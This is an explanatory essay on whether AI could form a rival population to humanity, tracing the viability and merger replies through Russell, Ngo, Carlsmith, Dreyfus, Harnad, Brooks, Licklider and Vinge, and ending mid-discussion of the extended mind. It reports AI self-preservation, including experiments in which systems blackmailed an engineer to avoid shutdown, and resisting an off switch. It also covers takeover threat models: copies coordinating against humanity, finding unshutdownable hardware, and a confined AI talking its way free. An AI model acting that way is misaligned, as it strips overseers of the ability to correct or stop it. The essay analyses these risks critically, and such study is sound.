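# Minds without bodies and merger with machines: can AI stand alone, and would humans join it rather than compete with it?

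## The threat of a rival population and two replies to it

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) treat advanced AI systems as a second population on Earth, a large group of capable agents that is separate from humanity, competes with it and wins. Critics have given two replies. Some hold that a mind made only of software cannot stand alone, because thinking, wanting, cooperating or merely staying in operation takes a body, living tissue or a human society (the viability reply). Others expect people to merge with AI through implants, other enhancements or deep dependence, so that there will be no separate populations to compete (the merger reply).

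The threat and both replies already appear in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that destroyed its machines after a civil war. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) describes the novel's debate. One party fears that people are building their own successors, and a lone opponent answers that machines are part of the human body, mere "extra-corporeal limbs". Butler also touches on viability. The writer who argues against the machines grants that they have only the "germ" of a reproductive system, then wonders whether a single advance might change that. The mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture, in which he said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage.

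### Language models, agents and bodies

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by training the program to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous quantity of human writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Because the program learns from what people wrote and said, Russell calls the result "imitation humans", in a talk that the Hindustan Times reported in *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026).

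In AI research, an agent is something that perceives and acts. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* applies the word to corporations, nations and even thermostats. Arguments about risk need a stricter definition. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses the term "agentic planning" for making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Most AI agents now on sale are language models that engineers have connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, until it reaches the goal or gives up.

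These agents are disembodied, meaning that they are software with no body of their own, although they may act through devices or people. Embodiment means having a body whose senses and movements shape what the system learns and does. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by lifting things, whereas a model trained only on text has only other words to learn from. There is a dispute over whether words alone can provide grounding, the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things in the world they are about.

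The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In a discussion with readers of his report *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) pointed out that this definition counts the agent's body as part of its environment, so the agent only sends the body instructions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across the whole range of mental work.) Anyone who thinks that bodies shape minds will object to this definition, well before the question of competition comes up.

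### The second species argument

Russell calls the threat the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Russell defines the problem as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines that are substantially more intelligent than they are.

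Ngo turned the comparison into what he calls the second species argument, on which humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. With the reasons that Ngo gives in his conclusion, it has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, that is, much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and some of the resulting goals will widen in scope.
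3. By default the goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate.
4. Such systems will gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo says the last step depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate. He trusts the first premise most, then the fourth, then the third, and the second least, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold. He also admits that his argument about goals may rely too heavily on seeing AI systems as human-like. A good part of the viability reply is an argument against the premise he trusts least, that these systems will have large goals and pursue them autonomously.

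The comparison with apes is weaker than its popularity suggests. Carlsmith reduces the argument to a single premise, that AGIs would resemble a second and more powerful advanced species, and a conclusion, that this is scary. He uses this version when he has only two sentences to make the case, and he calls it very far from airtight. In his longer treatment, he observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that in many settings a chimpanzee would probably do better than one person without help or schooling, which suggests that human dominance depends heavily on accumulated culture and technology. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Russell had already conceded this point in an early version of the analogy, saying in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that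 gorillas did not consciously design humans.

None of this removes the worry for either of them. Carlsmith doubts that humans will have adequate control over the design process. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later. Those figures come from a more specific argument with six premises, and he calls the estimate highly unstable. Russell has lately used the analogy differently, saying in an interview for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026) that chimpanzees cannot imagine nuclear weapons, and that people may be no better placed to imagine how they would lose control. That may be true, but someone who argues this way doesn't have to describe a mechanism, and the two replies are mostly about mechanisms.

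Both replies go after premises that Ngo's list leaves unstated:

5. AI systems can stand alone: they can think, pursue goals, organise themselves and in the end keep themselves running without people.
6. Humans and AI systems remain separate parties with separate interests.

The viability reply is that AI cannot stand alone, and the merger reply is that humans and AI will not stay separate. Some people who fear AI openly state the assumption that it can stand alone. *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 study of opinions about AI risk, sorted what speakers said into chains of reasoning, and seven chains from six speakers ended with AI as humanity's successor species. In those chains, people stop contributing anything necessary and become a "biological bottleneck", AI systems copy themselves and operate independently (or count as the next stage of development), and AI takes over the dominant role on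 Earth. Two further chains, both from one speaker, rested on natural selection among AI systems.

### Four senses of standing alone

A system can manage without people in one respect and fail completely in another, so "viability" needs four senses:

- Cognitive viability is thinking well: reasoning, planning and understanding the world without a body to learn through.
- Agential viability is having goals of one's own, as opposed to goals that somebody else supplied.
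- Social viability is doing without human society, including its language, its institutions and the knowledge it keeps producing.
- Material viability is keeping one's hardware running, which takes electricity, repairs and replacement parts.

Cognitive viability and material viability can exist separately. In his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI that has no human body but can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. This AI has cognitive viability because, by stipulation, it thinks as well as people do. It lacks material viability because somebody still has to run the power station and replace the failed drives. A bacterium has material viability without cognitive viability, since it feeds, repairs and copies itself without help but does not reason.

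Agential viability is the hardest of the four to define. A thermostat works towards a temperature its owner chose, and nobody would call that temperature the thermostat's own goal. Russell wants very capable machines to be like this too. In his proposed model, the machine has no interests of its own, and its only objective is to realise human preferences, which it is uncertain about at first.

Even so, a machine pursuing goals that people gave it can behave as if it had a will to live. Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that a machine will fail at its objective if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one will act beforehand to keep the switch out of reach, whether or not it cares about existing. He was arguing against Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, who held that AI systems will have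 no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in.

By 2026 Russell had added a second cause of the same behaviour. People want to stay alive and gain power, and he said a system that learns by imitating people is likely to end up with those objectives too. The Hindustan Times quotes him on experiments in which systems came to believe that an engineer was about to turn them off, searched his email, found something he should not have been doing and blackmailed him. The experimenters had arranged the threat of shutdown. The result as he describes it does not show whether the systems had a goal of their own, were pursuing a subgoal of an assigned task, or were imitating what people do in stories and in life, though the difference would matter little to the engineer.

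### Four grades of merger

Merger means any arrangement in which humans and AI work as one agent, or as one evolving unit, instead of as two separate parties. Augmentation, the raising of a person's mental abilities by devices, software or biological change, is the usual route to it. The proposals differ enormously in what they would do to a person, and they fall into four grades:

1. Everyday reliance. People hand tasks and decisions to AI systems through ordinary screens and keyboards, and would struggle to take them back.
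2. Continuous close coupling without surgery. A person and an AI system exchange information throughout the day, for example through glasses, an earpiece or sensors on the skin, and each adjusts to the other from moment to moment.
3. Brain implants. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Some BCIs sit on the scalp. At this grade surgeons place the device inside the skull, and an AI system works at the other end of the connection.
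4. Uploading. Software takes over the work of the brain, perhaps by running a detailed copy of its structure, and the biological organ drops out.

People already rely heavily on computers in everyday life. Russell gives the example of airlines, which first used them to help construct flight schedules, then to allocate crews and book seats, and later to reroute planes and rebook passengers after disruptions. On 3 April 2018, one computer fault significantly delayed or cancelled fifteen thousand flights in Europe. It is debatable whether this reliance counts as merger, and Russell himself describes it as a way of losing control. In *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he told NDTV that people hand over more and more of the running of civilisation, lose their own abilities through lack of use, and then depend on the machines still more.

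Closer coupling does not settle who is in charge either. *Human Compatible* describes a worker in an online-shopping warehouse who is more productive than her predecessors because robots bring her the storage bins. She and the machines work as one unit, but algorithms decide where she stands and which items she picks. For a merger to answer the second species argument, human wishes would have to retain real influence over what the combined unit does. The merger would also have to include most of the capable AI systems in the world, because any system left outside could still be a rival.

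### How the two replies bear on each other

If AI cannot stand alone, an AI system with goals and some foresight has a reason to keep people alive and working. That may favour partnership, and a partnership that neither side can leave begins to resemble one of the lower grades of merger. But the system's need for people does not guarantee them good terms. A system that depends on technicians needs only some of them, and it might obtain their labour by payment, deception or threats.

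If AI can stand alone, nothing holds it and humans together. They would have to choose to merge and then stay merged, possibly for a very long time, despite the temptation to drop the slower partner. In *AI Safety: Technology vs Species Threats*, the technology investor Elad Gil sees no clear reason why an AI would agree to this. He reports that some advocates conclude that people should force AI to merge with them while they still can. He also remarks that the AI researchers who favour merger often picture themselves among the first to merge.

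The two replies can also conflict. The strictest form of the viability reply holds that only living things can think or want. Uploading, the most complete form of merger, would make a person software on computers, with no living tissue. Anyone who accepts the strict view must therefore reject uploading along with the rival population. Implants avoid this conflict because the living brain stays in place, so a critic can consistently hold that AI will always need living partners and that implants will supply them.

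### Why dependence does not make AI safe

Gil comes close to arguing that, in the short run, an AI system that cannot survive without people cannot seriously threaten them. As long as AI controls no robots and moves physical things mainly through people, he argues, it fails too if most people die. Humanity could then survive the worst it might do, such as shutting down a hospital, hacking a power grid, or even causing a pandemic with an engineered virus. As a last resort, people could switch off every data centre and computer in the world and start again.

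Some of the danger from AI doesn't depend on a rival population. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from 2025, distinguishes the risk of accidents and misuse from the risk that AI systems adopt goals contrary to human interests. Someone using AI to design a more lethal pathogen, for example, doesn't need it to have goals of its own or keep itself running.

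Gil's last resort, the off switch, could also be damaging to use. Russell describes AI systems that do something harmful, such as shutting down air traffic control in the United States for several weeks, and then take over the internet when people try to switch them off. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* (2026), he says that shutting down the internet to regain control would cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed. He gave these figures in a public conversation, without a calculation. Even without them, the threat is clear, because AI depends on people, people have come to depend on computers, and either side can hurt the other by withdrawing. Everyday reliance on computers, which counts as the lowest grade of merger, makes the off switch more damaging to use.

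Karnofsky, who takes the point furthest, supposes that AI able to do roughly the same intellectual tasks as a human arrives around 2036. He uses estimates of computing power from a report by Ajeya Cotra. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, on those estimates the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Even without bodies, the copies could earn money, operate robots and military equipment from a distance, and recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property in their own names, where the authorities would have trouble noticing. He compares the copies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

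Karnofsky assumes that the copies coordinate against humanity and leaves the reasons for another essay, so his scenario is not evidence that they would. He grants that the copies would have a harder time if people could unplug their servers, but he thinks a population this large would probably find hardware that nobody could shut down, with human help if necessary.

Material dependence gives an AI that plans well a reason not to kill the people who maintain it, at least until it can replace them, but it doesn't protect them from an AI that plans badly. It also doesn't prevent AI from taking control while people continue the maintenance, and Ngo's conclusion requires only that AI control humanity's future. The dependence may be temporary too. Gil expects economic demand to produce robots that build houses, solar farms and data centres, and eventually robots that build their own factories.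 He regards giving AI a physical form as a one-way door because it leads to self-sufficient AI, which could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

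## 1965 to 1991: The first arguments that a mind needs a body

Gil's one-way door depends on an AI system becoming good at thinking before anyone gives it a physical form. Between 1965 and 1991, several philosophers, biologists and robot builders questioned that order. Most held that a body is part of what makes good thinking possible, so a program without one would fall short of cognitive viability long before its need for power stations and repairs became a problem.

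Their opponents were mostly functionalists, who held that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so brain tissue and silicon could have the same thoughts if they were organised in the same way. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, gave this view an engineering form by proposing that a physical system that manipulates symbols by rules has everything general intelligence requires. The Dreyfus brothers, who attacked this programme, traced it to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in the seventeenth century that reason is "nothing but reckoning".

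Showing that human minds grew out of bodies that move and feel is fairly easy, but a critic who wants to rule out a rival population of software has to show that no mind could arise in any other way, which is much harder.

### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate its new AI programme. In the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists whose early success in distilling quicksilver kept them trying to make gold. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the chess program he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

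Dreyfus thought much of the trouble lay in deciding which facts are relevant, and he used the example of betting on a horse race. A program might do well with the horse's age, jockey and past results. But the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, or the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, and either fact could decide the race. A program that checks every fact that might matter never finishes, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss what an intelligent person with the same information would notice. Dreyfus argued that people escape this dilemma because they can keep such possibilities on the fringe of awareness without listing them, tell the essential from the inessential, and leave a meaning vague until the task needs more precision.

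From this he predicted that computers would succeed at rote association and at simple formal tasks, such as tic-tac-toe or proofs in elementary logic, but make only limited progress at complex formal tasks such as chess. They would fail at everyday activities such as understanding ordinary language unless engineers invented an entirely different kind of computer. He recommended that people and computers work together in the meantime.

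The 1965 argument rests on how people process information and barely depends on the body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus used the body to explain where the sense of relevance comes from. Drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, he argued that people perceive through a half-formed expectation of the whole, which gives the details their meaning. Someone who reaches for water and sips milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment, because they are interpreting the sensation through the wrong expectation.

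These expectations, he said, belong to bodily skill. A person learning to drive or dance follows rules slowly and awkwardly, then at some point lets the body take over and no longer needs them. The skill also carries over from one sense or limb to another, so the same person can recognise a rough surface by hand, by foot or by eye. Human needs also organise the world in advance, so that relevant facts stand out. He took an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a gambler who wants to pick a winner reads in the obituaries that the jockey's mother died yesterday, and bets against what past results suggest. The gambler never had to sort that fact from everything else known about the jockey.

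Dreyfus claimed that people's sense of relevance comes from having bodies with skills and needs. He also made the stronger claim that a digital computer running rules cannot acquire this sense, even if it has wheels and mechanical arms. But he saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial embodied agent that thinks, using components sufficiently like those of a human being. He drew his account from human experience, so it is hard to tell from it how far a body could differ from ours and still give rise to a sense of relevance.

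The AI researcher Seymour Papert had already replied to the 1965 paper and to a 1967 article in which Dreyfus doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) objected that people's impressions of how they think do not show how a machine must get the same result. He argued that these impressions reveal little even about the brain, since a person looking at a clear blue sky sees no sign of the separate receptors in the retina. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one obvious algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work, and of ignoring what a computer with a million times the capacity might do. He added that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while the paper was in press.

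After the philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus wrote to the magazine that a catalogue of AI's failures did not prove intelligent machines impossible. He said optimists still had to show how to program the human context or do without it. That was a fair demand, but it is much weaker than claiming that intelligent machines can't be built.

His forecasts have turned out poorly. In 1972 he wrote that no one knew how to begin building a machine that types out speech, and that further progress was unlikely. Phones now do this routinely, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. The programs he attacked followed rules that people had written, but modern speech recognisers learn patterns from enormous numbers of recordings. Their success supports his doubts about hand-written rules and counts against his belief that recognising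 complex patterns takes a body.

### Harnad and the Chinese dictionary

A program might pick out the relevant words even if they mean nothing to it. The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a machine's symbols could have meanings of their own, rather than meanings people read into them. He was writing about symbol systems in a strict sense, in which explicit rules combine tokens purely by their shape and people can interpret the whole set of tokens consistently. The computer's token for "horse" could have any shape, as long as the rules treat it correctly.

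He then imagines someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a string of characters leads only to more characters, never to what any of them stand for. Harnad calls the task difficult but not impossible, because codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts. They manage it because they already have a first language and some experience of the world, and they can guess what an ancient people would have written about.

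A learner with no first language would have to learn Chinese, again from the dictionary alone, with nothing outside the characters to connect them to. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and that any purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position. In a footnote he says that the task would be just as impossible for someone with the entire body of Chinese literature. Language models trained only on text later gave reason to doubt that claim.

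Harnad's way out begins with the senses:

1. The system forms an internal copy of the pattern that each object casts on its sensors. By comparing copies it can tell two horses apart, but it cannot yet say that both are horses.
2. It learns which features reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. Harnad proposes a neural network for this step, meaning a program that learns patterns by adjusting the strengths of many connections.
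3. It attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features, and does the same for "stripes".
4. It combines the names. If "zebra" means a horse with stripes, the system can recognise a zebra the first time it meets one.

Most words can therefore take their meaning from other words, provided that some of them connect directly to sensory experience.

Functionalists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the symbol system to the world "in the right way", which might mean attaching cameras and other devices to a program that already thinks. Harnad answered that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of cognition. Both sides agree that a program needs some connection to the world, but they disagree about how much of cognition is involved in making it.

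The scheme is a plausible account of how people learn words. Harnad also makes the stronger claim that there is "only one viable route from sense to symbols", which runs from the ground up. Even this claim doesn't require living tissue or a human body. His scheme mostly sets movement aside, and a camera with a good learning network might satisfy it. He also says that grounding is strictly a problem for models of the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produce all the performance that engineers want, the symbols don't need to mean anything to the machine. The second species argument is also about performance, so the threat would remain even if Harnad were right about meaning.

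### Self-producing systems and *The Embodied Mind*

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tied the mind to life. In the early 1970s they coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, for what they took to be the defining feature of living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, and those components keep the network running and form the boundary between it and its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that carry out the reactions. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

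Maturana had already argued in 1970 that living is a process of cognition, even in organisms without a nervous system. If the converse is also true, and only self-producing systems have cognition, then a program on a computer that people build and repair has no mind, however well it plays chess. Later writers argued on similar grounds that software cannot have goals of its own.

A functionalist could accept much of this theory. Maturana and Varela defined living systems by their organisation, not their materials, and called such systems machines. In 1974, with Ricardo Uribe, they published a computer simulation in which a catalyst turns particles on a grid into links, the links join into a closed chain around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay. It is debatable whether the simulation produces itself or only depicts something that would. But the definition allows for artificial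 systems, and a population of robots that built its own factories and chips might come close to meeting it. Equating living with cognising is also partly a choice about words, and a system that plans very well is equally capable whether or not its planning is called cognition.

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that creatures bring forth a world of significance through their history of acting in it, rather than building an inner picture of a world that exists independently of them. They called this process enaction. Colour was one of their main examples, because animals with different visual systems and ways of life divide up the spectrum differently.

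They also drew on an experiment with kittens by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein raised the kittens in the dark, except during sessions when one kitten walked around a lighted enclosure and its harness pulled a second kitten along in a carrier. Both saw much the same things. Afterwards the kitten that had walked used its eyes normally, while the one that had ridden blundered about as if it could not see. This is good evidence that a kitten needs to move to learn to see. A functionalist can accept the result and say that movement gave the walking kitten information about how sights change with actions. Another kind of learner might get that information from another source, but the experiment cannot settle whether one exists.

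### Moravec and the age of skills

The roboticist Hans Moravec knew from his own work how hard seeing and moving are. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot he had programmed, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs because it stopped after every metre or so to work out where things were. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at checkers but fell far behind one-year-olds in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

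His explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. People are still bad at it, which is why they find it hard and why a machine does not need to be very good to match them. Evolution never selected people for playing chess, for example, and the whole state of a game fits on 64 squares that a program can represent exactly. By the time the book came out, chess programs were playing at master level, but no robot could have walked into an unfamiliar room, found the board and set up the pieces.

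Simon had noticed the same contrast in the 1960s. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that engineers would automate a flexible central nervous system long before they automated flexible senses, hands or legs. Simon found this encouraging because he thought the central nervous system did the thinking. Dreyfus asked what would follow if the nervous system's work depended on the system that moves the body. Moravec also believed that human reason rests on older sensory and motor knowledge, but as a functionalist he did not see this as a barrier. He put the computing power of a human brain at about ten trillion calculations a second and expected personal computers to reach that speed by around 2030. He looked forward to robots that would surpass their makers.

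Moravec's paradox therefore doesn't support the claim that a mind must have a body. It concerns the order in which machines gain abilities, and a skill's evolutionary age is only a rough guide to that order. Pulling away from a harmful touch, for example, is an ancient skill but simple to copy in a machine. Engineers can also use wheels and lasers, while evolution has to modify whatever animals already have. Hands have remained hard to copy, and Rodney Brooks wrote a sceptical essay about robot hands in 2025. If Moravec was broadly right, the first very capable AI systems would reason well and handle objects badly, much like the software in Karnofsky's scenario.

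### Brooks's layered robots

Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the evolutionary argument to building robots. He argued that evolution took much longer to produce creatures that move around and react than to get from them to language and expert knowledge, so engineers should start with moving and reacting. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) added that computer design had shaped researchers' models of thought, and that intelligence in living things works completely differently.

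Most robots of the time read their sensors, built a model of their surroundings, planned from it and only then moved. Brooks's paper *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985) replaced this sequence with a stack of behaviours: avoid objects, wander, explore, build maps, monitor changes, identify objects, plan changes to the world, and reason about how objects behave. Each layer runs all the way from sensors to motors. The engineer gets the bottom layer working, leaves it in place and adds the next one on top. Brooks called the design the subsumption architecture.

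His first robot of this kind, Allen, had sonar sensors to measure the distance to objects and a device that tracked how far it had travelled. It had three layers:

1. Avoid. The layer treats every sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder. It adds up the pushes and drives the robot in the resulting direction, and a separate reflex stops the robot if something is directly ahead. In a passage that How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* quotes, Brooks says that Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then "scurry away".
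2. Wander. Every ten seconds or so this layer picks a random heading. It adds the heading to the push from nearby obstacles and sends the sum to the motors in place of the avoid layer's command, which Brooks called suppression. Allen now roams about but still swerves around a chair, because the push from the chair is part of the sum. The stopping reflex works as before.
3. Explore. This layer uses the sonar to find a distant open place and sets a heading towards it, which suppresses the random heading from the wander layer. The new heading also goes into a sum with the push from obstacles. If a chair forces Allen off course, the explore layer detects the change from the distance readings and corrects the heading.

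Allen has no central map and no symbol for "chair". If the explore layer fails, the robot goes back to wandering, and if that fails too, it still avoids collisions. Critics thought Brooks rejected all internal representation. He later called this criticism invalid and said that a robot could have partial models of the world, in a passage reprinted in the 2020 retrospective *Intelligence without Representation*. He objected to traditional representation schemes and to explicit representations of goals.

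Brooks also made the stronger claim that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied that control without concepts might suit an insect, but that much of what people do requires thinking about absent or merely possible things, which sensors cannot detect. Allen's design showed that a machine could get by without a central model, but functionalists could point out that its layers were still software, simulated on an ordinary computer separate from the robot.

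One later robot, Genghis, had six legs and weighed about a kilogram. It walked over rough ground and followed people with no central controller for its legs. Another, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT looking for drink cans to pick up and carry away. Brooks and two colleagues founded iRobot in 1990, and its Roomba vacuum cleaner, which went on sale in 2002, brought the same approach into millions of homes.

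Herbert was very unreliable, however, and there is no record that it ever completed a can-collecting trip without a fault. A decade later, no robot built purely on Brooks's layers had matched what it could do. Engineers who worked with the design found that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so they could not design the layers separately. A small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle itself, could mean redesigning the whole controller. One robot, Toto, built simple maps from landmarks, but no purely layered robot achieved the planning and reasoning about objects at the top of Brooks's list. By the late 1990s many robot builders had settled on a hybrid that kept fast reactive behaviours at the bottom and put a planner with a model of the world back on top.

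## 1960 to 2014: From computer partners to merging with superintelligence

In 1965 Dreyfus advised that people and computers should work together in the meantime. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had already called for "very close coupling" between the two in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), because he wanted help with office work. By 2014 other writers were discussing a similar coupling as a way for people to remain able to compete with machines far more intelligent than they are.

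### Help with the clerical part of thinking

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He soon found that he was mostly keeping records, so he settled for a rougher account. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take. Licklider acknowledged that one man's observations of himself are weak evidence.

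He proposed to give the clerical part to a machine. The person would set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions, judge the results and handle rare situations for which the program had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It would also play a "clearly secondary" role in recognising what was relevant, a task that Dreyfus thought computers could not do.

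Licklider took the word symbiosis from biology. A fig tree cannot reproduce without a certain insect, and the insect's larvae cannot eat without the tree. He distinguished symbiosis from systems in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. People in those systems, he wrote, are there "more to help than to be helped". Russell's warehouse worker is in that position, so by Licklider's standard she is not the machine's partner.

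Much of the paper is about equipment. A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so Licklider wanted many users to share it, and he imagined a network of "thinking centers" that people would reach over leased lines. Language was another obstacle, because programmers had to spell out every step for a computer, whereas people can give one another goals. He hoped that computers would learn to work from goals too, as today's AI agents do.

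Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. His comparison with the fig tree fails in this respect, because the tree always needs the insect. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers made the main advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, although Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

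The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a theory for the programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as parts of one system, so changing any part could change what the whole system could do. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried writing with it. If every pencil were that clumsy, he argued, people would write less and organise their thoughts differently. In 1968 he demonstrated a working system with a mouse, linked documents and two people editing the same text from different places.

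Engelbart also observed that a person affects the world only through "limited motor channels" and learns about it through limited senses. Elon Musk later made a similar observation his main argument for brain implants, but Engelbart responded to it with better screens, controls and training. Engelbart and Licklider both kept the computer outside the body, and neither was trying to protect humanity from rival machines.

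### Amplification as a road to superintelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, worried that machines would become rivals to humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used the statistician I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more intelligent one. Vinge called the resulting break with the past the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

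He did not think anyone could prevent it. A law against advanced AI would only ensure that somebody else built it first, because the economic and military advantages were so large. He thought confining such an AI would fail too, because a mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that set it free. People might still influence which kind of superhuman intelligence came first. One candidate was what he called intelligence amplification, in which computers and networks make people more intelligent.

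Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. Engineers could extend that mind without fully understanding it and rebuilding it. Amplification was already under way, often without its developers noticing. He guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Amplification also let people take part. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors and remember where they came from, which might soften whatever injustice followed.

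Most of the projects he suggested were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He was cautious about implants. A link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. But the faster link would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, so he wondered about installing the connection while a brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. Even if the experiments succeeded, the method would not help adults already alive when superintelligent AI arrived.

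Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but concluded that he could not. One reader of his draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, and Vinge thought a mind that engineers built from scratch might turn out kinder than one that evolved from a predator. This is a serious problem for the merger reply, because the human wishes it promises to keep in charge include cruel ones. Vinge also thought that progress in AI would often help amplification, and the reverse, so anyone who pursued merger as an alternative to AI might also bring AI closer.

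### Otto's notebook

Whether a person and a computer can form one mind also depends on where a mind ends. In *The extended mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that it need not end at the skull. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 300 to rotate it on the screen by choosing and pressing a button. They press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, it is hard to say why the button's work is not.

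Their best-known case concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the fact to mind. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They list four features of the case:

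1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and that is why it is in the notebook.

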